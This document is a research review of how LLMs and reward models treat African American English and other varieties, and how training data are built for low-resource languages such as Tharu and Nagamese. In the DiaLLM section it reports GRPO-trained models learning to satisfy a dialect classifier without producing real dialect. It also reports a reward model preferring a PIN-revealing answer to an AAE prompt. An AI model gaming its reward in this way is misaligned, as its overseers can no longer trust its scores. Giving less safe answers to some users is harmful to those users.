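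In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test on 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a common benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. A program then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE, using ten grammar rules and ten pronunciation rules.

In standard English, the models gave the better answer a higher score in 70% to 89% of cases. In AAE, their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the answer "1234" higher when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot trained on such scores could become less safe for people who write in AAE.

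The researchers next compared the scores each model gave to the same answer in standard English and in AAE. When the prompt was in standard English, all 17 models gave the standard English answer a higher score, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. These are values of Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to the spread in the data; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When the prompt was in AAE, all the models still scored the standard English answer higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85, though the difference was slightly smaller for 13 of them. Reinforcement learning with these scores would steer a chatbot towards standard English whichever variety its users wrote in.

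The results were different for text written by people. Mire and colleagues had 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, with human-written standard English versions. Nine models scored AAE higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no reliable difference. Ten of the 17 effects were below 0.2 in size, and the largest, at 0.65, favoured AAE.

The clear penalty therefore appears only on machine-converted text, which can be unnatural. Students who spoke AAE rated text converted with the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One converted answer about blood-test results spells "upload" as "uploat". The reward models may have reacted to strange spelling as much as to AAE.

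The human-written texts don't settle the question either, because they weren't chatbot answers and the models scored them without a prompt. The drop in accuracy and the steering towards standard English were also measured on converted text. As the researchers acknowledge, both measurements need repeating with prompts and answers written by AAE speakers.

### Gaps at every stage of training

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, August 2026) compares how models handle African American English (AAE) and standard English, from tokenisation through to the final answer. Tokenisers split AAE tweets into slightly more pieces, about 0.07 extra tokens per word. For example, "buildin'" can take three tokens where "building" takes one. But this doesn't explain why models answer AAE questions less accurately. When Elle made nine models read text one character at a time, the accuracy gap widened in five of them and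 narrowed in four.

For pretraining, Elle compared gradients, which are the changes a text would cause to a base model's weights if the model trained on it. Two versions of the same problem should cause similar changes. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, the AAE and standard versions of a problem scored 0.35, while two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text changed its gradient about as much as switching to AAE did, with a score of 0.36.

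Elle also gave ten reward models the same reasoning questions in standard English and AAE, each followed by the same answer. Eight of the models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small, and which version scored higher depended on the subject. On average, the models gave higher scores to the standard English version for questions about algorithms and to the AAE version for logic and planning.

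The pattern was different for single words scored as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence of a preference for AAE, because the words also differ in meaning and "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question.

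These results are compatible with those of Mire and colleagues. Elle changed the question and kept the answer the same, whereas Mire and colleagues got their strongest results on answers rewritten by a program. AAE speakers wrote Elle's questions, and in both studies the reward models' preferences were mostly small and inconsistent on AAE written by people.

Elle trained no models, so the study can't show which training stage causes the average 3.09-point loss of accuracy on AAE questions. But a gap that already exists in base models can't come from fine-tuning data alone. A reward model can also inherit preferences from the model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When asked for the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma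 scored "Love" highest and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data, and the difference between the two families persisted. The paper is about values, but a reward model could inherit a preference for one variety of English in the same way.

Kou and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of the training stages. They wrote 287 requests in standard English and six other varieties, and tested ten series of open models whose developers had released a version from every training stage. They measured how far a model's replies moved towards the user's variety, ignoring words copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies to two versions of a request differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means the replies didn't differ at all.

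Fine-tuning lowered OLMo-2-7B's scores for both British spelling and African American English (AAE). The British spelling score fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. The AAE score was much lower to begin with, at 0.022, and fell to nearly zero after SFT. The DPO version could still write AAE when asked, producing AAE features at 57% of the rate in authentic text.

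Replies that all look standard can still hide unequal training, so the researchers also examined what each stage rewarded. They took two replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how much the stage had changed the log-probability per token of each:

matching bonus = (change for matching reply − change for standard reply, after the dialect request) − (the same difference, after the standard request)

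Suppose that, after an AAE request, DPO lowers the log-probability per token of an AAE reply by 0.05 and that of a standard English reply by 0.02, a difference of −0.03. After a standard English request, the difference is −0.01. The bonus is −0.03 minus −0.01, or −0.02, so DPO has discouraged AAE replies more for the AAE speaker than for the standard English user. The actual bonus for AAE in OLMo-2-7B was −0.018, which changes the relative odds by a factor of about six over a 100-token reply.

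After the researchers adjusted for how probable each reply had been beforehand, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten series. But they chose this test after registering their plan, and the planned analysis gave a clear result for only two of the ten. The test also compares spelling, for British and Australian English, with grammar and vocabulary, for AAE and Singlish. A model can write "colour" without changing anything else in a sentence, so the result may not reflect social prestige.

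A developer who finds a dialect gap in a fine-tuned model should check the baseline results before replacing any data. If the gap existed before fine-tuning, cleaner preference pairs may stop it growing but probably won't remove it.

### Continuing a text that someone wrote in AAE

Standard English may be a reasonable choice for a chatbot's own reply, but it is harder to defend when the model is finishing a user's message. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026) tested six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on 17,479 tweets in African American English and standard English versions written by Gemini. Each model saw the start of a tweet and two possible endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

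The standard ending was more predictable on average for all six models, even after an AAE opening. But Gemini wrote the standard endings, while people wrote the AAE ones. Machine-written text tends to be easier for language models to predict, so some of the difference may not be due to dialect.

When the researchers asked the models directly which ending was better, most still chose standard English, but the results were less uniform. Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time after an AAE opening, and DeepSeek-R1 split almost evenly. Gemma-3 instead chose AAE 63.4% of the time. That preference may not be stable, because Gemma-3 chose AAE only 42.9% of the time on the 2,000 pairs set aside for testing remedies.

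The models' judgements of the tweets changed with dialect too. Asked whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, they gave the AAE and standard versions different labels in 13% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. These figures leave out tweets whose label also changed when Gemini translated the standard version back into AAE, so general inconsistency should explain little of the difference. (Posts that labellers wrongly mark as toxic because of their dialect are the subject of a later section.)

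The audit then compared several remedies. Context-aware decoding gives the preceding text more weight when the model chooses its next token. The LoRA version trained a low-rank adapter on endings that matched the dialect of their openings. Activation steering needs no training of the model's weights. It finds the average difference between the model's activations on AAE and on standard text, then adds a vector in that direction to four layers while the model runs. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening:

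| Model | Untreated | Context-aware decoding | LoRA | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 39.4% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral | 29.5% | 33.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3 | 42.9% | 46.2% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3% | 47.2% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering also worked better than instructions or examples in the prompt, and after standard openings it reduced the share of standard endings chosen by at most 3 points. Three AAE speakers compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from a steered model. They judged the steered text the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered text in 9.8%. All three were members of the research team, so an outside panel would give stronger evidence. Even with steering, the models picked the standard ending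 in a third to a half of cases.

### "Delve" and the labellers' English

Preference data may also make a model overuse particular words. After ChatGPT appeared, "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One popular explanation is that companies hired labellers in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" was supposedly an everyday word, and that the labellers favoured text that resembled their own English. The argument became heated when Nigerians objected to the American essayist Paul Graham's claim that only ChatGPT uses "delve". *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) includes this dispute among its sources.

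Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, checked 21 overused words in texts from different countries' varieties of English and found no sign that the words were especially common in any variety. This counts against the popular explanation that the overuse comes from a particular variety, but doesn't refute it, because most varieties had only about a million words of text, too few to measure a rare word reliably.

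In a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B complete 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the instruction-tuned model used it 51.4 times. The base model's figure represents about one occurrence in the whole sample, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but "underscore" also rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did. The change must have come after pretraining. It could have come from SFT or DPO, though Juzek and Ward consider preference training more likely.

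They then tested whether people prefer the words that tuning had promoted. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between two versions of an abstract. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of these favoured the version with more of the promoted words.

Even a small preference like this could affect a model, because DPO tends to exaggerate slight majorities. With β set to 0.1, fitting this preference would multiply the relative odds of the preferred answer by about 2.6.

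But the evidence for the preference is weaker than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis accounts for differences between people and abstracts, but it tests whether the average differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would be an even split. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split.

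The experiment couldn't test the claim about the labellers' own English, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere and the researchers had removed "delve" and the other best-known words in case participants recognised them. Juzek and Ward leave the cause open. The labellers' dialect or youth might explain the preference, or people skimming an unfamiliar text might take certain words as a sign of quality.

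A developer with access to the training signals is much better placed to find out why a model favours a word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same task. The habit spread to conversations without that personality, and further training on the models' own answers may have reinforced it. A reward for style can therefore promote a word without any labeller's dialect being involved, though this doesn't tell us where "delve" came from.

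### Which variety to answer in

These measurements don't determine how a model should reply. Mire and colleagues treat a reward model's preference for standard replies as a bias, yet some AAE speakers share that preference. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans what they would want from a model in seven situations. Most answers favoured either standard English or a setting that lets the user switch. Standard English was the more popular choice for email and other formal uses, while participants were more open to a model automatically matching their dialect in text messages.

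Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Voice*, had people evaluate conversations with chatbots. Chatbots that wrote African American English (AAE) did no better than those that wrote standard English, even among AAE speakers, although people preferred an African American voice when the chatbot spoke. The participants were judging other people's conversations, so they might have felt differently about a chatbot talking to them.

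The argument for mirroring is that people naturally adapt to each other's speech, and that a chatbot which always answers in standard English reinforces the idea that other varieties are inferior. The main argument against it is that a model has to guess what the user speaks and can easily produce a caricature. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, other Black Americans generally found AI-written AAE about as authentic as transcribed speech, but they rated Llama's imitations of tweets as slightly mocking. (Training a model to write a vernacular well comes in the next section.)

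Using Standard English by default, with an easy way to switch, best fits the survey results. But users have to find the setting, and a survey of Black Americans doesn't show what Nigerians or Singaporeans want. Kou and colleagues found that five commercial chatbots already answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin but almost never answered AAE in AAE. They didn't ask whether Pidgin speakers want replies in Pidgin.

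The choice is simpler for other tasks. A model that completes or edits someone's message should keep that person's variety unless asked to change it. A model that judges a message should reach the same verdict in either variety, whatever language it replies in.

The forum can test this before it fine-tunes anything. Members who speak AAE could write several hundred comments and questions, and others who know both varieties could write standard versions. The staff would count how often the model's verdict or the quality of its advice changes between the two versions. They should also include pairs of differently worded comments within the same variety, because changes between those show that the model is unstable, not that it is reacting to dialect. A set of informal comments in standard English would help separate a reaction to AAE from a reaction to casual writing.

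Detecting a small gap takes many pairs. If the model gets only the standard version right in 7% of pairs and only the AAE version right in 3%, the staff would need about 500 pairs for a good chance of detecting the 4-point gap, which is the same size as the one Mire and colleagues found. A forum that tested 50 comments would probably miss it.

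## Building training data for a local language or vernacular

Even a model that serves speakers of AAE badly has been trained on a great deal of English. But general-purpose models have been trained on so little Tharu, a language spoken by about 1.7 million people in the lowlands of Nepal and India, that they often begin a sentence in it and finish in Hindi. If the music forum opened a board for such a language, the staff would have to create most of the training examples themselves, and their choices would determine what the model treats as the language.

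### Variety, script and register

Tharu has several dialects and no standard spelling. *TharuChat* (Panth and Maiti, 2026) presents 3,955 prompts and answers used to train a Tharu chatbot. About 70% are in the Rana dialect, 20% in Dangaura, and 10% in Kochila and other dialects. Rana has the largest share because Panth and Maiti had Rana folk tales to work from, so the shares reflect the available material rather than the number of speakers. The chatbot may therefore answer a Dangaura speaker with Rana verb forms. Panth and Maiti consider the mixture useful because the chatbot also learned forms that speakers of both dialects should understand, but they report no test of this with speakers.

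Script is a separate choice. *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) draws on 558,827 comments from twelve channels. About a third were in English, a third in Bengali script, and 24% in "Banglish", which is Bengali typed in Latin letters and mixed with English. Banglish made up 52% of the comments on beauty videos, while Bengali script made up 51% of those on cooking videos. A model trained only on Bengali script would miss most of what the beauty audience writes. Software can produce text in a missing script. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a pretraining collection for 22 Indian languages that includes romanised text. But a program probably spells more consistently than people do, so the test set should contain comments typed by people.

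Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that the communities concerned should help to select the kinds of text, define the labels and check the difficult cases, and that review boards should include their representatives. The argument rests on principle and is not supported by an experiment. Members of a community also rarely all agree. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, took a small step towards dealing with this by recruiting three judges of Nigerian English, from Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa backgrounds.

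On the forum, the members who write the language could choose its variety, spelling and script, while the staff keep authority over the rules. The members should agree on each dialect's share of the data before anyone collects text, because otherwise the dialect with the most folk tales will get the largest share.

### Finding where the existing model fails

Even a model trained on the right script can misread one group's way of writing. Islam and colleagues used a general Banglish model to sort comments into positive, neutral and negative. On beauty videos, where viewers mostly post short, emphatic praise, it agreed with the human labels 81.1% of the time. On health and fitness videos it managed only 54.3%. Viewers there ask long factual questions about diet and exercise, which the labellers often took as warmly meant and the model took as neutral or hostile. (Whether a question about a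 diet plan is "positive" is itself a debatable reading.)

The researchers labelled 1,000 comments from each category and fine-tuned the model separately for each, using 900 comments per category for training and cross-validation. With the same number of labelled comments, accuracy rose by 23.7 points for health and fitness, to 78.0%, but by only 3.9 points for beauty, to 85.0%.

The larger gain needs qualification because 71% of the health and fitness comments were positive, so a program that labelled everything positive would have scored 71%. The set contained only 21 negative comments, and the F1 score for that class rose from 0.20 to 0.36. After fine-tuning, the model labelled 1.3% of the category's Banglish comments negative, down from 18.1%, and the researchers consider the new figure almost certainly too low. A forum that wants to find abuse should therefore look for extra hostile comments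 to label, because a random sample may contain very few.

Islam and colleagues advise labelling a small sample of each segment before deciding where to focus the rest of the effort. In their own study, 100 labels per category would have been enough to make the 27-point gap between 54% and 81% accuracy clear, since the standard errors would have been about 5 and 4 points. They could have used those 200 labels to decide where the other 1,800 would help most. In the forum, the segments might be dialects, scripts or topics.

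### Translating English examples

Translation is the cheapest way to get a large dataset. *UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma et al., 2025) used a language model to translate nearly seven million reasoning and mathematics examples into 13 Indian languages, far more than a team of speakers could write.

A speaker of the language can easily spot some translation errors. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found its Basque translations generally good, but one instruction to translate a sentence into English had become an instruction to translate it into Basque. Other problems remain even when the translation is perfect. In *Pragyaan* (2025), Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a small herb to grow in the backyard. The answer in an English dataset might be thyme or rosemary, and a faithful Hindi translation would keep it, but an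 Indian user would more likely expect holy basil, mint or curry leaves.

Translated text also keeps traces of its source language, which linguists call translationese. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found that smaller models often preferred a translated-sounding Swedish sentence to an idiomatic one, especially when shown the English original. *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly* (Kunz, 2026) found that models learning Swedish develop a preference for idiomatic phrasing slowly and lose it quickly. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes, citing both studies, that instruction tuning on translated data weakens this preference. People who check translations should therefore score meaning and naturalness separately, as native speakers did for *Wolof-Adapted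 Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026).

A machine-translated test can hide damage from fine-tuning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared a base model with three versions fine-tuned on Greek text from a commercial model family, which also translated most of the mathematics test. The base model scored 95.6% on 250 problems translated by people and 90.7% on the machine-translated ones, while all three fine-tuned versions scored slightly higher on the machine-translated problems because they had been trained on that family's style of Greek. Without the 250 human translations, the researchers would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model better at mathematics.

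### How translated data compare with native data

The cleanest comparisons of native and translated text come from pretraining. In *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), models pretrained on native Norwegian text did better on Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the public broadcaster than models pretrained on translations. The results in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) are more favourable to translation. On two of its three tasks, models pretrained on translated Indonesian or Tamil did almost as well as those pretrained on native text, or slightly better. On the third, the native Indonesian models led by 3 to 11 points. When native text was scarce, training on translations first and native text second often worked better than training on native text alone.

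For fine-tuning, Chitale and colleagues compared their translated examples with about two million new ones. To write the new ones, a language model drew on Wikipedia pages in each Indian language, including pages on festivals, food and crafts. The researchers trained two models on each set separately and on both together:

| Training data | Llama, understanding | Llama, writing | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, writing |
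|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 12.7 | 56.2 | 28.6 |
| Translated | 41.5 | 8.2 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| Wikipedia-based | 48.5 | 19.7 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Both | 44.0 | 32.3 | 59.2 | 32.7 |

The understanding score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The writing score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the characters in a model's translations and summaries match those in reference texts.

Chitale and colleagues conclude that their approach is better than naive translation, but the two training sets also cover different tasks. The Wikipedia-based set includes translation and summarisation, the same tasks as the writing test, while the translated set consists of tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and reading comprehension. Phi-4's drop from 28.6 to 1.8 may mean only that it had learned to treat every prompt as a reasoning problem.

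A second test asked the models practical questions like those Indian users ask, and GPT-4o chose the better of two models' answers. The Wikipedia-based version of Phi-4 won 52% of its comparisons and the translated version won 46%, yet the translated version got the higher Elo rating, which also depends on the strength of the opponents. GPT-4o may also be an unreliable judge, since it agreed with native speakers only 45 to 60% of the time on fluency and on keeping a consistent persona.

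The evidence supports translating data where the answer doesn't depend on place, as in arithmetic, and looking for native text where it does. As a compromise, *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs answers in native Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages. This suits supervised fine-tuning, which usually trains the model only on the answers. A model trained this way still needs testing with Luxembourgish prompts.

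### Machine drafts that speakers correct

A model can also write examples directly in the language, for speakers to correct. Maiti, Pandey and Mandal (2025), in *NagaNLP*, did this for Nagamese, a creole based on Assamese that people across Nagaland in north-east India use as a common language. It is mainly spoken and has little presence online. The researchers proceeded in four steps:

1. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a linguist learning Nagamese from a speaker.
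2. They gave it authentic articles and social media posts, answered its questions about grammar and corrected its mistakes.
3. They had it write up what it had learned as a grammar.
4. They had it generate conversations in batches, repeating the grammar rules and authentic texts between batches to stop the language from drifting.

Three of the four annotators were native speakers, and native speakers corrected the conversations. This produced 10,018 pairs of about 31 tokens each, so most of the answers must be very short. The researchers used 8,014 of the pairs to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B with a low-rank adapter. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token; a value of 4 is like choosing among four equally likely tokens. The fine-tuned model's perplexity on unseen pairs was 3.85, compared with 96.76 for the original model with three examples in the prompt.

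The Tharu project adapted this method. Panth and Maiti gave Gemini grammar rules and folk tales, then asked it for questions and answers about farming, citizenship papers, festivals and other parts of local life. The drafts often put Tharu words into Hindi sentences or mixed two dialects within a sentence. Speakers rewrote the obvious cases, but some Hindi and Awadhi influence remains. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on 3,116 pairs took one modest graphics processor of the kind free online services provide. Perplexity fell from above 88 to 6.42 with the first 779 pairs, then to 4.33, 3.40 and 2.88 with three more batches of the same size. Each batch lowered perplexity less than the one before, although the researchers describe the decline as linear.

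Low perplexity is weak evidence that either model produces the language well. In both projects the test pairs came from the same Gemini drafts as the training pairs, so a model could score well by learning Gemini's version of Tharu, including its Hindi word order. The Greek study detected this problem with its 250 human translations. Neither project reports having independent speakers rate the finished chatbot's answers. A few hundred such ratings would be more informative than the perplexity figures.

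Maiti and colleagues measured the value of correction for labeling parts of speech and names, but not for conversations. They trained models once on raw machine output and once on the version that speakers had corrected. Correction raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.90 for parts of speech and from 0.62 to 0.75 for names. The test set had only 22 sentences, and the speakers had corrected the labels as well as the language, so these figures don't measure how much correction improved the chatbot.

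### Local answers to ordinary questions

Rachamalla and colleagues at the Indian company Krutrim used more human labour to build *Pragyaan*, which contains 22,500 demonstrations and 100,000 preference pairs in ten Indian languages. A model either translated English prompts and answers from existing datasets, or expanded a set of English prompts, answered them and translated the results. Fifty in-house annotators then edited the translations. They could change the content as well as the grammar, for example by replacing a foreign dish with a local one. Editing was necessary because the raw translations scored only about 3.6 for grammar on a five-point scale in Hindi, Telugu and Punjabi.

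The researchers also recorded how Indian each demonstration was:

| Prompt | Answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | Asked for breakfast ideas, suggests pancakes and cereal | 32.0% |
| General | Indian | Asked for breakfast ideas, suggests idli and dosa | 10.2% |
| Names India | Indian | Asked for Indian breakfast ideas, suggests idli and dosa | 57.8% |

The second row matters most for a model's default behaviour. A model can learn from the third row to talk about India when a user mentions it, and still suggest pancakes when the user doesn't. About three quarters of the general prompts have general answers. Many of these answers must be on subjects like arithmetic, where no local answer exists, but a developer should check how many of the rest teach the model a foreign default.

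The measured benefit is modest. Rachamalla and colleagues trained two models on the preference pairs with DPO, and a judge model compared their answers from before and after training. They report that the Krutrim model "wins or draws" in 60.4% of cases, which combines 31.7% wins with 28.6% draws, against 29.9% losses. Even with 900 test items, a 1.8-point lead could easily arise by chance. Llama-3-8B did better, with 35.0% wins and 26.1% losses. The reference answers came from *UPDESH*, a dataset written by language models, so the test is weak evidence of whether Indian users would prefer the new answers.

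### Collecting from speakers

Text and speech from people who use the language should bring in the fewest foreign assumptions. According to the news outlet Rest of World, the start-up TuluAI collects data in Tulu, a language of about 2 million people in the Indian state of Karnataka. It holds workshops in rural areas, where residents, particularly women and older people, tell stories or act out everyday conversations and learn to record and label the material. Other speakers send voice notes over WhatsApp, and annotators check the transcripts. The founder, Amrith Shenava, avoids machine-translated and AI-generated text because it contains invented words and faulty grammar.

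He says a one- or two-day workshop yields more than 150 hours of labelled speech and text. Collecting that much in two eight-hour days would take at least ten people contributing without a break. Aakhor AI, which works on Assamese and Bodo, gathers over 5,000 clips of 20 to 60 seconds in a three-month campaign, or roughly 28 to 83 hours in total. It uses simple prompts, such as "Talk about your morning tea". It also records each speaker's dialect and region so that larger dialects don't crowd out smaller ones.

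Someone has to turn stories and voice notes into prompts and answers before they can serve as demonstrations, and that person's assumptions enter the data. The collectors' choice of topics matters too, since a thousand clips about tea contain little about how to settle a quarrel. Neither start-up has published a comparison of its models with ones trained on translations or corrected drafts, so the case for their method still rests on what people contributed rather than on measured results.

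Pay varies, and projects often don't disclose it. Rachamalla and colleagues say their annotators earned local market rates. Chitale and colleagues paid $2 per item to have native speakers rate examples, which they describe as well above the usual rate. At that price, one rating for each Tharu pair would cost about $7,900, and one for each Nagamese pair about $20,000. Writing a good answer takes longer than rating one, so original examples would cost considerably more. Rest of World mentions no payment to contributors to TuluAI or Aakhor AI. Aakhor's co-founder says contributors are driven by a shared goal and feel ownership when their voices help preserve the language.

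People can feel they own a dataset without controlling how it is used. TuluAI uses personal data only with explicit permission, a stricter standard than most datasets of public comments meet. Islam and colleagues, for instance, removed names and contact details from the YouTube comments but did not ask the commenters for permission. Even when a speaker agrees to have a story recorded, that doesn't settle who may copy the recording, whether the company may sell a model trained on it, or what happens if she changes her mind. Zaghouani calls for clear rules on consent and access, and a way to seek redress.

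The forum could put these points in a short agreement in the members' own language. If each example had an anonymous contributor number, as each rating does, staff could remove a person's contributions before the next training run. Removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder, and the forum should explain this in the agreement.

### Understanding a vernacular and writing it

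As with AAE, a model may understand a variety much better than it writes it. The Nagamese model scored 35.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when translating into English, but only 14.3 when translating from English into Nagamese. Scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Developers therefore need separate tests, and often separate training data, for the two skills.

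*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag et al., 2026) compared two ways of adapting three open models to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. Both began with further pretraining on 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. The first then used standard-English demonstrations, followed by preference training on all three dialects together. The second then targeted a single dialect throughout, using demonstrations that a program had rewritten with that dialect's grammar.

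Neither standard nor dialect-specific fine-tuning was consistently better for understanding. On tasks rewritten in AAE, which neither method targeted, Qwen scored 65.6% after standard fine-tuning and 53 to 58% after fine-tuning on one of the three dialects, but Llama and Gemma scored higher after dialect-specific fine-tuning.

Targeting made a clearer difference to writing. Two people familiar with each variety compared answers from versions of Llama without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons, leaving out ties, in which they found the first version more dialectal:

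| Comparison | Indian | Northern British | Australian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect fine-tuning against an ordinary instruction-tuned model | 84% | 87% | 48% |
| GRPO for one dialect against GRPO for all three | 71% | 85% | 34% |
| GRPO for one dialect against dialect fine-tuning alone | 55% | 38% | 46% |

GRPO added little. Most of its reward came from a classifier that scored answers for dialect features, and the GRPO-trained models scored highest on it. But when the raters chose among three preference-training methods, they picked GRPO least often for all three varieties. A separate count found fewer visible dialect features in the answers from Llama and Qwen after GRPO. The models had apparently learned to score well on the classifier without writing in a way that people recognised as dialect.

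Scores for understanding would not have revealed any of this, because preference training barely changed them. The comparison is limited, though, because the two routes used different training data, there were only 25 prompts, and the Australian raters hardly agreed with each other.

More dialect features aren't necessarily better. One targeted model wrote of decisions that "align with me core values", mixing a Northern British pronoun with corporate English. Oh and colleagues argue that earlier projects confused the features people use with the features a model should use. They had native linguists judge whether people use each feature in a standard catalogue of dialect grammar, and whether a model should. Depending on the dialect, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the features for a model. For example, they all agreed that people often say "like" as a filler and that a model shouldn't.

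The 90% figure overstates the difference between speakers and models, because the linguists also found that the catalogue's information about speakers was often wrong or out of date. In a more convincing direct comparison, native speakers of six varieties saw two versions of a chatbot's reply, one using the grammar approved for models and the other using the grammar people use. They preferred the first in 81% of cases on average and the second in 4%. Indian speakers preferred the first in only 53% of cases and chose neither in most of the rest.

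Each training conversation can contain two registers. The user's turns should sound like real members of the community, including their filler words, because the model has to understand such language. It won't learn to write that way as long as it is trained only on the answers. The model's turns should use a style that speakers have approved for a chatbot. This style keeps local vocabulary and spelling, so an Irish user would still read about a "hot press" instead of a linen closet. For Tharu or Nagamese, the style should be a register within the language, since a reply in standard Hindi or Assamese would defeat the purpose.

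### Whether a language brings its speakers' values

Some evidence suggests that a language carries its speakers' values. Zaghouani cites fieldwork in Senegal by the political scientist Frederic Schaffer, who found that Wolof speakers use *demokaraasi* to stress collective security and solidarity more than a choice between candidates. A model that treats the word as a translation of "democracy" will misread them, but training on text written by Wolof speakers could teach it what they mean. The Norwegian results suggest the same is true of local knowledge, since models learned idioms and quiz answers from native text that they did not learn from translations.

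But a model can learn what a word means to people without adopting their view. An anthropologist can explain *demokaraasi* accurately and still prefer competitive elections. Similarly, a model could learn the meaning from Wolof text while its recommendations follow the answers that someone wrote for fine-tuning. As in the herb example, a chatbot can write flawless Hindi and still recommend thyme. Bhatia and colleagues found that models moved towards the stances in their demonstrations, and those demonstrations need not express the views of the language's speakers. If a developer translated WildChat into Tharu and fine-tuned a model on it, the model would probably still learn to refuse to take sides.

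Speakers of a language also don't share a single set of values. Ali and colleagues found wide disagreement within every group they studied. The practical advice that speakers need can differ too. The Tharu chatbot, when asked where to apply for citizenship, names the district administration office, which is right for Nepal but doesn't help a Tharu speaker in India.

It therefore seems safest to treat fluency and values as separate goals, each with its own examples and tests. A developer could have speakers write answers to several hundred questions of judgement, and have a program translate English answers to the same questions. The developer could then fine-tune one copy of a model on each set and ask both copies new questions in the local language. If both write it equally well but recommend different things, the difference in values came from the training answers, not the language. Comparing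 their recommendations with those of a range of speakers would show whose values each copy reflects.

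## Writing safety labels for local speech

A chatbot or filter for a local board also has to recognise abuse there, and abuse labels depend heavily on who reads the text. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowd workers had labelled for hateful, offensive or abusive language. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the first collection (correlation 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

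A classifier trained on the first collection reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that labellers had not called offensive, it flagged 46.3% of those written in AAE and 9.0% of those written in English associated with white users. Its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), presumably because labellers had called most of the AAE tweets offensive. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the problem.

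The researchers then gave 1,351 tweets to new workers. With no extra information, the workers said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have been lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. Without verdicts from AAE speakers for comparison, we can't tell how many of the changed labels became right.

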